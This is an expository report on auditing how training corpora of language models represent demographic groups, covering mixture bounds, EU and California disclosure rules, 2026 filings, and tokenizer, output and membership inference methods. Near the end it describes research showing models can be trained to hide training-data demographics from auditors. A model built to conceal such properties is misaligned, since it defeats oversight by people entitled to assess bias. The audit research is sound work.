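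A source's share of the training mixture can differ from its share of the collected text, because some sources are repeated more than others. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reports that training went through the Wikipedia text about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. A sentence from Wikipedia therefore appeared nearly eight times as often, on average, as one from Common Crawl. Wikipedia made up about 0.6 percent of the collected tokens but 3 percent of the training mixture. An auditor who finds a percentage in a technical report has to check whether it describes the collected text or the training mixture.

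A source list can name a dataset without identifying the version used for training. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists FineWeb-2, a public web corpus in more than 1,000 languages, as a source for the Apertus 1.5 models. But the institute filtered that corpus again for toxicity and quality. It also removed websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including their pages in crawls going back to 2013. Someone who downloads FineWeb-2 today and counts identity terms will therefore count some text that the institute removed. An auditor can get much closer to the training text by using the institute's published processing code.

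The words for groups change over time, so a word list based on current usage will miss more mentions in older pages, and a label such as "news" doesn't show how many older pages a source contains. Dodge and colleagues looked up a million C4 addresses in the Internet Archive and estimated that 92 percent of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019. By this estimate, only about 8 percent were older, though some of those dated from 10 to 20 years before the crawl. The Archive had records for only about 65 percent of C4's addresses, and it sometimes records a page months after someone writes it.

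### Where a page is stored and who wrote it

The country where a page is hosted is another kind of source label. In Dodge and colleagues' sample of C4 web addresses, about 89,800 (51.3 percent) were hosted in the United States and about 27 in Nigeria.

The sample is large enough to measure the American share to within a quarter of a percentage point, but the label shows where a page is stored, which may not be where its author lives. Many websites rent space in foreign data centers, and some keep copies in several countries so that pages load faster. A lookup may then return the copy nearest to the researcher instead of the original. If people in Nigeria wrote one in 1,000 of the pages stored in the United States, those 90 pages would more than triple Nigeria's total.

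Web addresses give better evidence about some publishers. Only the US military can use addresses that end in .mil. C4 contains 33.9 million tokens from these addresses and 1.2 million from the British defense ministry's websites. An auditor can be confident who published this text, but would still have to read or search it to learn how it describes Iraqis or women.

### When most of the mixture is "web"

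Mixture tables tend to give the least detail about the sources that matter most. In GPT-3's mixture, filtered Common Crawl and a second web collection together made up 82 percent. If the prevalence of African American Language in that web text were between the figures for DCLM-Baseline and RefinedWeb, the African American Language in it would make up between 0.008 and 0.1 percent of the whole mixture. Exact percentages for books and Wikipedia would do little to narrow this range.

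The "web" label also covers very different kinds of writing. Besides patents and news, the 25 websites that supply the most text to C4 include open-access scientific journals, the document-sharing site Scribd and a site for stock-market advice. A developer could replace all the personal blogs in a corpus with the same amount of text from product pages, and the "web" percentage would not change.

### Bounds for unexamined text

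When part of a corpus is out of reach, an auditor can calculate the lowest and highest prevalence compatible with the rest. Let u be the unexamined share, p the prevalence in the examined text and q the unknown prevalence in the unexamined text. The total is

(1 − u)p + uq

If a share u of a corpus is unexamined and the prevalence in the rest is p, the overall prevalence must be between (1 − u)p and (1 − u)p + u, because the prevalence in the unexamined part must be between 0 and 1. For example, if 5 percent of a corpus is unexamined and the prevalence elsewhere is 0.2 percent, the overall prevalence is between 0.19 and 5.19 percent.

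The upper bound assumes that every unexamined document has the property, which is rarely plausible. If the auditor can justify a limit of 5 percent for q, the share of unexamined documents with the property, the range narrows to 0.19 to 0.44 percent. The best justification is a random sample of the unexamined text, which can be very small. Zero cases in n documents imply an upper limit of about 3/n, so 60 documents are enough if none of them has the property.

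| Highest prevalence allowed in the unexamined 5% | Range for the whole corpus | Unexamined documents to read, if none has the property |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.19% to 5.19% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.19% to 0.44% | 60 |
| 1% | 0.19% to 0.24% | 300 |
| 0.2% | 0.19% to 0.20% | 1,500 |

A developer who cannot release licensed text could let an outside auditor read 300 random documents on its premises.

Without such a sample, the auditor has to argue from similar text. For example, if ten other collections of licensed news all have a prevalence below 2 percent, a limit of 5 percent for an eleventh seems reasonable. The argument is weaker when the reason for withholding the text is related to its content. Books out of copyright are mostly old, so they are poor evidence about how recent novels describe gay or disabled characters. A low prevalence in the examined text also does not justify a low limit for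 the rest, since a single lyrics website or disability forum could have a prevalence far above 5 percent.

The value of u depends on whether we count documents or tokens. Deas and colleagues could examine only the non-copyrighted parts of The Pile and RedPajama. The parts missing from The Pile include Books3, a collection of books that made up about one in 1,000 of the original documents but about 12 percent of the text. Losing Books3 therefore adds at most about 0.1 percentage points to the upper bound when counting documents, but about 12 when counting tokens.

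The same reasoning shows how secure a comparison is. Suppose group A has a prevalence of 0.2 percent in the examined text, group B has 0.1 percent, and 5 percent of the corpus is unexamined. B can overtake A only if

q(B) − q(A) > (1 − u)/u × [p(A) − p(B)] = 19 × 0.1 = 1.9 percentage points

An auditor can then judge whether the missing text could plausibly favor B by that much, which is often easier than estimating either group's prevalence.

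These bounds treat p as exact. If sampling puts p between 0.17 and 0.23 percent, the auditor should use 0.17 percent for the lower bound and 0.23 percent for the upper bound. With q limited to 5 percent, the range becomes 0.16 to 0.47 percent.

### What the disclosure laws ask for

All these calculations require u, which outsiders can learn only from the developer. The European Union and California now require developers to publish information about their training data, but neither requires them to disclose u.

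The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to seek fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

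One stated aim of the form is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination, but the form is poorly suited to this. The European Commission does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". Providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They describe demographic characteristics of the overall data only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to provide. A provider that has never audited its corpus can therefore leave this description out.

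Providers should give more detail on the form about crawled websites, including the geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics of the content and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of text. Smaller companies may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. Even a list that fully meets this requirement would omit most small websites, which may include many that minority communities run for themselves.

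The form's section on removing content covers only illegal material and expressly excludes "data selection practices" meant to improve a model. Providers therefore do not have to describe their quality filters there, even though these filters can remove far more text about people than word lists do.

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to provide a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop them. Developers must give the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and the purpose of any cleaning or modification, and must disclose whether the data includes personal information. California's definition of personal information covers characteristics such as race and religion but excludes publicly available information, so a developer could answer "no" even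 if its web corpus mentions people's religions.

| Audit question | EU form | California law |
|---|---|---|
| How much text is there? | One of three ranges | An estimate or range |
| Which public datasets can an auditor download? | Names and links for large ones | Sources or owners, in summary |
| What share comes from each source? | Not required | Not required |
| Which languages does it cover? | A description | Not specifically required |
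| What did filters remove? | Measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |
| How often does it mention each group? | Only if readily available | Not required |
| How does it describe each group? | Not required | Not required |

### What developers filed in 2026

Developers were slow to comply with the EU rule. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that OpenAI and Google had published only brief descriptions of their training data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by January 12, 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but had none.

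Four filings from the summer of 2026 show what an auditor can expect: the one for Apertus, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family.

| Filing | Public text datasets named | Crawled websites | "Other relevant characteristics" |
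|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl, no version | Kinds of website | Aims for broad coverage of topics, regions and languages |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl, no version | Kinds of website, and endings such as .com | Row missing |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro family | None | Sectors such as education and law | Types of data, such as code and video |
| Swiss National AI Institute, Apertus 1.5 | FineWeb-2 and others, with links | No description | Licenses, opt-outs and filtering |

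None of the four gives a figure for any demographic group. OpenAI and Anthropic each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which could mean 11 trillion or 100 trillion. Anthropic describes languages more specifically than OpenAI does, mentioning Basque and Breton, but gives no amounts. Google's summary covers a family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so an auditor cannot tell whether the models' training data differed.

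The filings help an auditor identify what is missing. Anthropic reports using licensed datasets, private datasets, users' conversations, synthetic text and "acquired physical texts". Outsiders cannot sample any of these, so u is certainly above zero. But the filing does not give the size of any category, and without an upper limit on u, the upper bound on prevalence is 100 percent.

Apertus is the exception because an auditor can download its main datasets, apply the published filters and count what remains. Its filing is still incomplete because it contains "yes" answers to the questions about crawlers and synthetic data but no description of either.

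These gaps are typical. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) reviewed 39 summaries and reported that most providers name Common Crawl without giving the version and that none lists the specific websites it crawled. The lab grades summaries for transparency and usefulness, based on 242 checks of how clear, complete and accessible the documents are. Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+. A high grade therefore means that a provider has filled in the form well, but an auditor may still have to do all the demographic counting.

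Annex XI of the AI Act, which Díaz and colleagues cite, requires technical documentation on the provenance and main characteristics of training data and on methods to detect identifiable biases. Providers must give this documentation to the AI Office on request but do not have to publish it. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*), not the representation of groups.

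### Labels for topic and format

Developers could make the "web" category more informative without releasing any text. In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig and colleagues introduced WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics, such as religion, health or crime and law, and one of 24 formats, such as news article, personal blog or comment section. Combining topic and format gives 576 kinds of page. They had a large language model label a set of pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to label the rest.

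An auditor can use the labels as strata for sampling and to help separate tone from subject. If "Arab" appears near more negative words than "Jewish" in the corpus as a whole but not among news articles on the same topic, the overall gap probably comes from differences in subject matter. Domain names are less useful for this, because a newspaper covers many topics and the same topic can appear on thousands of websites.

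A table of topics does not show how a corpus presents a group. To find out how often a group and a topic occur together, an auditor needs both labels on the same documents. If 10 percent of documents are about crime and 2 percent mention Muslims, anywhere from none to all of the documents that mention Muslims could be about crime.

Labels can nevertheless narrow the bounds for text that stays private. In the earlier example, 5 percent of the corpus was unexamined, and a limit of 5 percent on the prevalence in that text gave an upper bound of 0.44 percent for the whole corpus. Suppose the developer discloses that four fifths of the unexamined text is software documentation, and suppose the prevalence in public software documentation is at most 0.1 percent. If the 5 percent limit then applies only to the remaining fifth, the average limit for the unexamined text falls to 1.08 percent and the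 upper bound for the corpus to 0.24 percent. The auditor has to trust the developer's labels and assume that private documentation resembles the public kind.

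## Estimating the composition of a corpus that is withheld

Topic labels help only if the developer supplies them. When a developer discloses neither the text nor its proportions, researchers have tried to estimate the proportions from the model's tokenizer and output, which both depend on the training data. Many companies publish the tokenizer of a closed model so that customers can estimate the cost of a query, and anyone with access to a model can collect its output. Estimates of a corpus's composition can be good for the main languages and fair for the largest sources, but their errors are usually larger than the share of the corpus that mentions any one group.

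### The order of merge rules

Most developers build their tokenizers with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts from single bytes, which in English are roughly single letters, and counts how often each adjacent pair occurs in a collection of text. It merges the most frequent pair into a new token, recounts, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a token, and a later merge may combine "th" and "e" into "the".

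The order of the merges therefore shows which pair was most common at each step. For example, the 52nd merge in the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4o is a semicolon followed by a line break, which suggests that the text contained a lot of computer code. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the order of merges to estimate the proportions of different kinds of text in a tokenizer's training data.

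Suppose a tokenizer's training text consisted only of English and code, and an auditor has samples of both. The table gives the number of times each pair occurs per 1,000 pairs.

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 6 |
| | 2 | 26 |
| in | 20 | 8 |

Let e be the share of English. If the first merge was "th", that pair must have been at least as common as "()":

30e + 6(1 − e) ≥ 2e + 26(1 − e), so e ≥ 0.42

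If the second merge was "()", it must have been at least as common as "in":

2e + 26(1 − e) ≥ 20e + 8(1 − e), so e ≤ 0.50

Two merges are enough to show that English made up 42 to 50 percent of the text. Each further merge adds more inequalities, and finding the proportions that satisfy them is a linear program. The auditor's samples never match the original text exactly, so some inequalities will conflict. Hayase and colleagues therefore allow violations and choose the proportions that minimize the total violation.

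In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five languages, the method's typical error was about 0.02 percentage points, compared with 20 points for random guessing. (These figures are converted from the published squared errors.) The error was about 1.3 points for five kinds of mainly English text, such as web pages, books and Wikipedia, which are harder to tell apart because they share most of their vocabulary.

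Accuracy also depends on having samples that resemble the tokenizer's training data. With ten languages, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points when Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia samples for tokenizers trained on web pages. An auditor of a commercial tokenizer has to expect some mismatch of this kind.

### What commercial tokenizers suggest

Hayase and colleagues then applied the method to commercial tokenizers, all from 2024 or earlier.

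| Tokenizer | Estimated training text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.1% English |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% code, 3.2% languages other than English |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% languages other than English, including 1.6% Arabic and 1.4% Hindi |
| Mistral NeMo | 46.6% languages other than English |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57.5% code, 38.8% English, 3.7% other languages |
| Llama 1 | 23.1% books, 11.3% English web pages |

The Llama figures conflict with Meta's report that the model's training data was 82 percent web pages and 4.5 percent books. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, with more books. If so, the estimate could be right about the tokenizer's training data and still badly mislead an auditor about the model's. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's tokenizer come from GPT-3.5's, so only the 27,744 merges that Meta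 added contain information about Meta's data.

A developer could also stop publishing the merge rules. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model can work without them, and that the vocabulary alone is harder to exploit.

A demographic audit can use the language estimates only as weights, because they do not show how often Hindi text, for example, mentions Muslims or disabled people. Treating "text that mentions disabled people" as a separate category would probably fail, because such text shares nearly all its vocabulary with other English text. Even an error of 1.3 points, like the one for books and web pages, would be several times the prevalence of most groups.

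### Estimating the frequency of single words

BPE usually numbers tokens in the order it creates them, so a low number suggests a common token. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, used these numbers to study GPT-4o's Chinese data. Experts labeled 46.6 percent (773) of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters as "polluted", mostly because they came from gambling or pornography.

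This figure is a share of the vocabulary, which can be very different from a share of the text. A gambling slogan takes up one place in the vocabulary whether it occurs a thousand times or a million. To estimate frequency, the researchers trained tokenizers on open corpora and measured how a token's ID number relates to its share of the text. They then used this relationship to estimate that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5 percent of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, though nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate.

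*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, refined the method and tested it on SmolLM, a small model with public training data. The average relative error for single tokens was about 5.7 percent. However, the method works with the logarithm of each token's share of the corpus. If the error is also a percentage of that logarithm, an error of this size would make the estimated share wrong by a factor of nearly two for a token that makes up one in 100,000 tokens.

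An auditor could use this method to look up "Muslim" or "deaf", provided that each is a single token, though neither study tried this. It would be the closest substitute for a keyword count of a closed corpus, but a poor one, because "Muslim" and "Muslims" may be separate tokens and "wheelchair users" has no token of its own. The auditor also cannot read the passages, and so cannot exclude phrases like "blind date" from the count for "blind" or measure how writers describe blind people.

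### Working backward from generated text

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimate a mixture from text that the model writes. This avoids the problem that the tokenizer may come from different data. The method has four steps:

1. The auditor fixes a list of categories, such as web pages, code and books, and trains a classifier on labeled documents from a public corpus. Luo and colleagues used 5,000 documents per category.
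2. The auditor runs the classifier on other labeled documents and records the average probability it gives each category. The result is a confusion matrix, which shows how often the classifier mistakes one category for another.
3. The auditor gives the model neutral prompts, meant to avoid steering it toward any subject or style, and classifies what it writes.
4. A program finds the proportions that, after passing through the confusion matrix, come closest to the classifier's average output. No proportion may be negative, and together they must add up to 1.

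In symbols, let πᵢ be the share of category i and Cᵢⱼ the average probability that the classifier gives category j to text from category i. The program chooses the shares so that, for every category j,

π₁C₁ⱼ + π₂C₂ⱼ + π₃C₃ⱼ + … ≈ the classifier's average output for j

and it minimizes the sum of the squared differences. With two categories, this is essentially the Rogan-Gladen correction for prevalence. Suppose there are three categories and the classifier behaves as follows:

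| True category | Classified as web | Classified as books | Classified as Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Books | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| Wikipedia | 20% | 2% | 78% |

If the classifier's output for the model's text averages 74.5 percent web, 16.5 percent books and 9 percent Wikipedia, the only mixture that fits exactly is 80 percent web, 15 percent books and 5 percent Wikipedia. The uncorrected output would overstate Wikipedia's share by four percentage points.

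### How accurate the mixtures are

Luo and colleagues tested the method on open models whose developers had published the mixture. They measured overlap, which is 100 percent minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares. With six categories, overlap was 94.46 percent for OLMo-1B, an early model in Ai2's Olmo family. They then fixed all their settings and applied the method to Olmo 3, where overlap was 86.41 percent. Overlap was 65.98 percent for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, with 17 categories, and 30.37 percent for StarCoder, a model trained on code in 87 programming languages.

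The correction in the last step contributes little to these results. Without it, the overlap for OLMo-1B was 92.77 percent. The correction added less than two points for OLMo-1B and the other general-purpose models, and about four points for StarCoder.

High overlap is also easier to achieve than it seems, because web pages dominate most general-purpose corpora. An auditor who knew only that web text made up 82 percent of GPT-3's mixture could achieve it without examining the model, by guessing 80 percent web and 4 percent for each of the other five categories.

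| Model | Overlap with LLMSurgeon | Overlap with the guess |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.46% | 89.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 89.18% | 84.5% |
| Olmo 3 | 86.41% | 88.3% |
| LLaMA-7B | 95.14% | 97.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 94.26% | 97.0% |
| Amber-13B | 78.87% | 80.7% |

The guess does better for four of the six models. It would fail for an unusual corpus, but LLMSurgeon is also less accurate on those. When Luo and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture with 70 percent books, the overlap was only 50.15 percent, compared with 87.53 percent for a mixture of mostly web pages.

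The overlap also depends on the prompts. With prompts for explanatory writing, it fell from 94.46 to 22.71 percent for OLMo-1B but rose from 78.87 to 91.53 percent for Amber-13B. An auditor of a closed model does not know the true mixture, and so cannot tell which prompts work best for that model.

### Why small categories disappear

An overlap score gives little weight to small categories, which are the ones that resemble demographic content in size.

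| Category | OLMo-1B, true | OLMo-1B, estimated | Olmo 3, true | Olmo 3, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.10% | 83.99% | 76.88% | 75.37% |
| Code from GitHub | 13.40% | 12.89% | 7.06% | 12.38% |
| Wikipedia | 0.10% | 2.04% | 0.04% | 8.31% |
| Books | 0.20% | 0.91% | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 2.30% | 0.09% | 0.82% | 0.09% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.90% | 0.08% | 2.60% | 0.40% |

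The estimate for Wikipedia is 20 times too high for OLMo-1B and about 200 times too high for Olmo 3. An auditor of Olmo 3 would conclude that the model trained on more than twice as much text from Wikipedia as from books, when its training data contained about 300 times as much text from books as from Wikipedia.

Such errors can arise in the three-category example if the web-style text that a model writes is slightly more encyclopedic than real web pages. Suppose the classifier therefore labels 8 percent of it as Wikipedia instead of 6. The estimated share of Wikipedia then rises from 5 to 7.2 percent. If the true share were 0.1 percent, the same error would raise the estimate to about 2.5 percent. This is again the problem of false positives in rare categories, except that the auditor cannot sample the corpus to measure them.

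Estimates can also miss large categories that resemble others. Java made up 13.04 percent of StarCoder's data and JavaScript 9.70 percent, but the estimate for both was zero. Luo and colleagues point to a low average error of 1.8 percentage points per language, but the average share across the 87 languages is only about 1.1 percent.

The method also cannot separate sources that contain similar text. When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and the rest of Common Crawl as two categories, the overlap for LLaMA-7B fell from 95.14 to 42.42 percent. They recommend merging such categories. This is sensible for estimating a mixture, but it hides the large differences in African American Language among corpora from Common Crawl.

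Luo and colleagues ran one experiment on text closer to what an auditor might look for. They trained small models on mixtures with 5, 10 or 20 percent of the tokens replaced by text from a dataset of toxic prompts. The estimates were 7.90, 12.00 and 22.73 percent. Because the estimates rise with the true share, the method could help a developer decide which model to examine first. But each estimate is two to three percentage points too high, an error larger than the entire share of hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' random sample, which was 0.7 percent.

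Applying the method to groups would raise further problems. The categories must not overlap, but one passage can mention both women and Muslims. The auditor must also list every category in advance, because the method will assign any other text to a listed category. Finally, the method assumes that the model's text about a subject resembles the training text about it. A model that has learned to write politely about disabled people would do so whatever its corpus contains, which would break this assumption.

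The proportions in a model's output can also change when developers teach it to follow instructions after pretraining. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that models with only pretraining predicted human dialogue and their own output about equally well, but instruction-tuned models predicted their own output much better. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that instruction tuning may distort their estimates.

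### Testing whether a text was in the corpus

Membership inference addresses the narrower question of whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text and treats unusually good prediction as a sign that the model was trained on it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that this produces many false positives, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. For example, a model might predict the standard wording of a copyright notice almost perfectly without having seen the particular page it came from.

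Stronger methods correct for this by training reference models, some with the text and some without it. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest methods on models of up to a billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. The method beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the probability that a random text from the training data gets a higher score than a random text from outside it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

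Some earlier studies reported better results, but *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to a flaw in the tests. Researchers had often drawn the training texts from before a certain date and the other texts from after it, so a method could succeed by recognizing newer topics or wording. In fair comparisons, most methods did no better than guessing.

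It is hard to detect whether a document was in the training data, partly because developers now train larger models on more text and pass over it fewer times, so each document leaves a weaker trace, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. It can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. If 200 websites carry the same press release and a developer collected 199 of the copies, the last copy is not in the training data, but the model has still learned its text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason.

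### Why adding up the answers does not give proportions

Even a perfect membership test would not show what share of a corpus comes from each source. Suppose an auditor tests 5,000 web pages and 5,000 Wikipedia articles, and the test correctly finds that all of them were in the training data. The corpus may still contain a thousand times as many web pages as Wikipedia articles, because the auditor chose how many of each to test.

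Luo and colleagues compared LLMSurgeon with 11 membership inference methods. They tested each method on 5,000 documents per category and treated each category's share of the positive answers as its share of the corpus. If every answer were positive, all six categories would get equal shares, which for LLaMA-7B gives an overlap of 35.1 percent. Five of the 11 methods scored within 0.3 points of that. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they detect membership, and comparing LLMSurgeon with them makes it look better than comparing it with a simple guess does. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that these methods were designed for a different task.

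Unequal error rates also distort the estimate. If a test detects 80 percent of the code in a training set but only 20 percent of the blog posts, counting its detections will overstate the amount of code relative to blog posts.

Membership signals are more useful when an auditor combines them across a whole collection. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) did this for Pythia models and reliably identified training data from every part of The Pile that it tested. An auditor could use such a test to check whether a developer trained on a particular disability forum. But the test needs comparable text that was certainly not in the training data, and posts written after the training date would again differ in topic and wording.

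Rossi and colleagues' partial solution uses random strings that already appear in many documents, such as cryptographic codes and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate new strings in the same format and check whether the model assigns higher probability to the real ones. This works better for collections of code than for a forum or a church newsletter, which may contain few such strings.

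Dataset usage inference estimates what fraction of a known collection a developer used. In *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) generate artificial texts or images for comparison, but they tested their method on image generators. If it worked equally well for text, an auditor might find that a developer had used 60 percent of a forum with 10,000 posts. At 200 tokens per post, the corpus would then contain at least 1.2 million tokens from people on that forum. This minimum is useful, but it does not measure how much similar text came from elsewhere.

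### Inferring the share of women directly

Two studies have tried to infer a demographic group's share of the training data from a model, but neither examined pretraining data. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, using versions of the dataset in which 30, 50 or 70 percent of the patients were female. They prompted each model with openings such as "Hi, Chatdoctor, I have a medical question", collected 2,000 responses per prompt, and had GPT-4o label the patient's gender in each response.

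The method worked well when the models had trained on both sides of the conversation. The average error was between 0.6 and 5.6 percentage points, depending on the model and the true share. When the models had trained only to produce the doctor's answers, the error reached 47 points. Before any medical training, the models already wrote about female patients 63 to 68 percent of the time, and training on the answers alone may have done little to change that share.

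For the models trained on answers, a second method reduced the error to between 7 and 22 points. Huang and colleagues trained dozens of additional models on datasets with known shares of women, recorded how often each used certain words, and learned to predict the share from those frequencies. Doing the same for a pretraining corpus would require pretraining dozens of large models on similar text, which few auditors could afford.

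Subjects that models tend to avoid are harder to measure. Childbirth came up in 10.6 percent of a larger set of conversations, but the estimates from generated text were off by 4.6 to 8.0 percentage points. Before the medical training, one of the models mentioned childbirth in only 0.28 percent of its responses. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had discouraged mentions of childbirth. The same could happen with sexual orientation or religion.

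These conditions were also far easier than a corpus audit would face. Nearly every conversation was about a patient whose gender could be identified, and the shares were between 30 and 70 percent. In a pretraining corpus, most documents mention no member of a given group, and the auditor would have to estimate shares of a fraction of a percent.

A follow-up paper, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), showed that a developer can deliberately hide the share of women in the training data. The researchers took models that had learned from both sides of the conversation and trained them further to write about female and male patients equally often. The average error of the estimate from generated text rose from 3.5 percentage points to about 14 with one training method and 17 with another. An auditor who ignored the model and always answered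 "50 percent" would have been off by 13. The researchers present this as a way to protect confidential data but warn that it could also hide demographic bias in training data from people who ought to know about it.

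## What a partly known corpus shows about bias in a model

Auditors often want to use a corpus to explain a bias in a model trained on it. This explanation depends on three claims: the corpus contains an association, such as one between nurses and women; the model shows a matching association; and the association in the corpus caused the one in the model. An auditor can establish the first claim by counting and the second by testing the model. A match between the two does not establish the third, because the model could have learned the association in later training or from text the auditor never saw.

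### Two ethnic groups in C4

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with UnifiedQA, a question-answering model that other researchers made by fine-tuning T5, which was pretrained on C4. They asked it 294,000 questions covering 15 ethnicities. Each question names people of two ethnicities and gives no basis for choosing either. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the question is "Who was a bad driver?" A companion question is about something positive. An answer counts in an ethnicity's favor if the model picks that ethnicity for a positive question or the other one for a negative question.

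"Jewish" had the highest score, 67.1 percent, while "Arab" had 37.0 percent and "African" 36.6 percent. "African" is harder to search for because it is also part of "African-American", so Dodge and colleagues chose "Jewish" and "Arab" when they counted positive words in C4. "Jewish" again had the higher figure, 73.2 percent against 65.7 percent. They present this as support for the common assumption that such biases come from pretraining data, but acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

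A comparison of only two groups is very little evidence. Even if C4 had no influence on the model, the corpus and the model would favor the same group half the time. Comparing all 15 ethnicities would be a much better test, because a correlation above about 0.51 would be unlikely to arise by chance. The association could also have come from the question-answering data used to turn T5 into UnifiedQA.

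The sizes of the two gaps are not comparable either. The model had to pick one of two people, so even a tiny preference, if consistent, could lead it to pick the same group every time. The model's gap of 30 points and C4's gap of 7.5 therefore don't show that the model made the bias four times as strong.

### Diseases in The Pile

In a broader comparison, *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear in The Pile within 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. They then took Pythia and Mamba models, which were trained only on The Pile, and measured the probability that the models assigned to sentences stating that people with a given disease usually belong to a given group. For each disease, this let them rank the groups by the corpus counts and by each model's probabilities.

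Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that the corpus and the models align regardless of the models' size and design, but their detailed results show weaker agreement. They describe the agreement on the top-ranked racial group as "generally poor". Pacific Islanders ranked last in both the corpus and the models, but Hispanic people ranked second to last in the models for almost every disease, while Indigenous people ranked second to last in the corpus for 86 of the 89 diseases. For gender, larger models generally matched the corpus less closely than smaller ones did.

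The counts may be part of the problem. Chen and colleagues could not practically check the meaning of each word across the whole corpus, so "white blood cells" could count as a mention of white people. White people ranked first in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, so a model that ranked them first for every disease would match the corpus 87 times without having learned anything about particular diseases. Dividing each count by the group's total mentions in the corpus, as pointwise mutual information does, would give a better test.

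The study also compared the rankings with official US health statistics, which were available for 15 of the diseases. The measure was Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of groups in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six groups form 15 pairs. If two rankings agree on ten pairs and disagree on five, Kendall's τ is 0.33. That is also the highest agreement with the health statistics that Chen and colleagues found for any Llama, Mistral or Qwen model. For the Pythia and Mamba models, that agreement was near zero. Most of these models agreed better with The Pile, especially on gender. This is some evidence that they learned from associations in the text and not from the actual distribution of disease, but the poor agreement on race shows that a raw count may predict little.

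A closed model's biases cannot be compared with its own training data. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) instead compares biases in GPT-4, whose training data is undisclosed, with disease associations in datasets that developers often use. A match would show that GPT-4's associations resemble those in commonly used text, but not that GPT-4 was trained on the passages in question.

### Thousands of words in image captions

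Comparing many words at once makes a chance match much less likely. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, did this for a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. They used software to label the apparent gender of the people in the images. For each of more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they then took the images whose captions contain the word and calculated what share show women, leaving out images that show both women and men.

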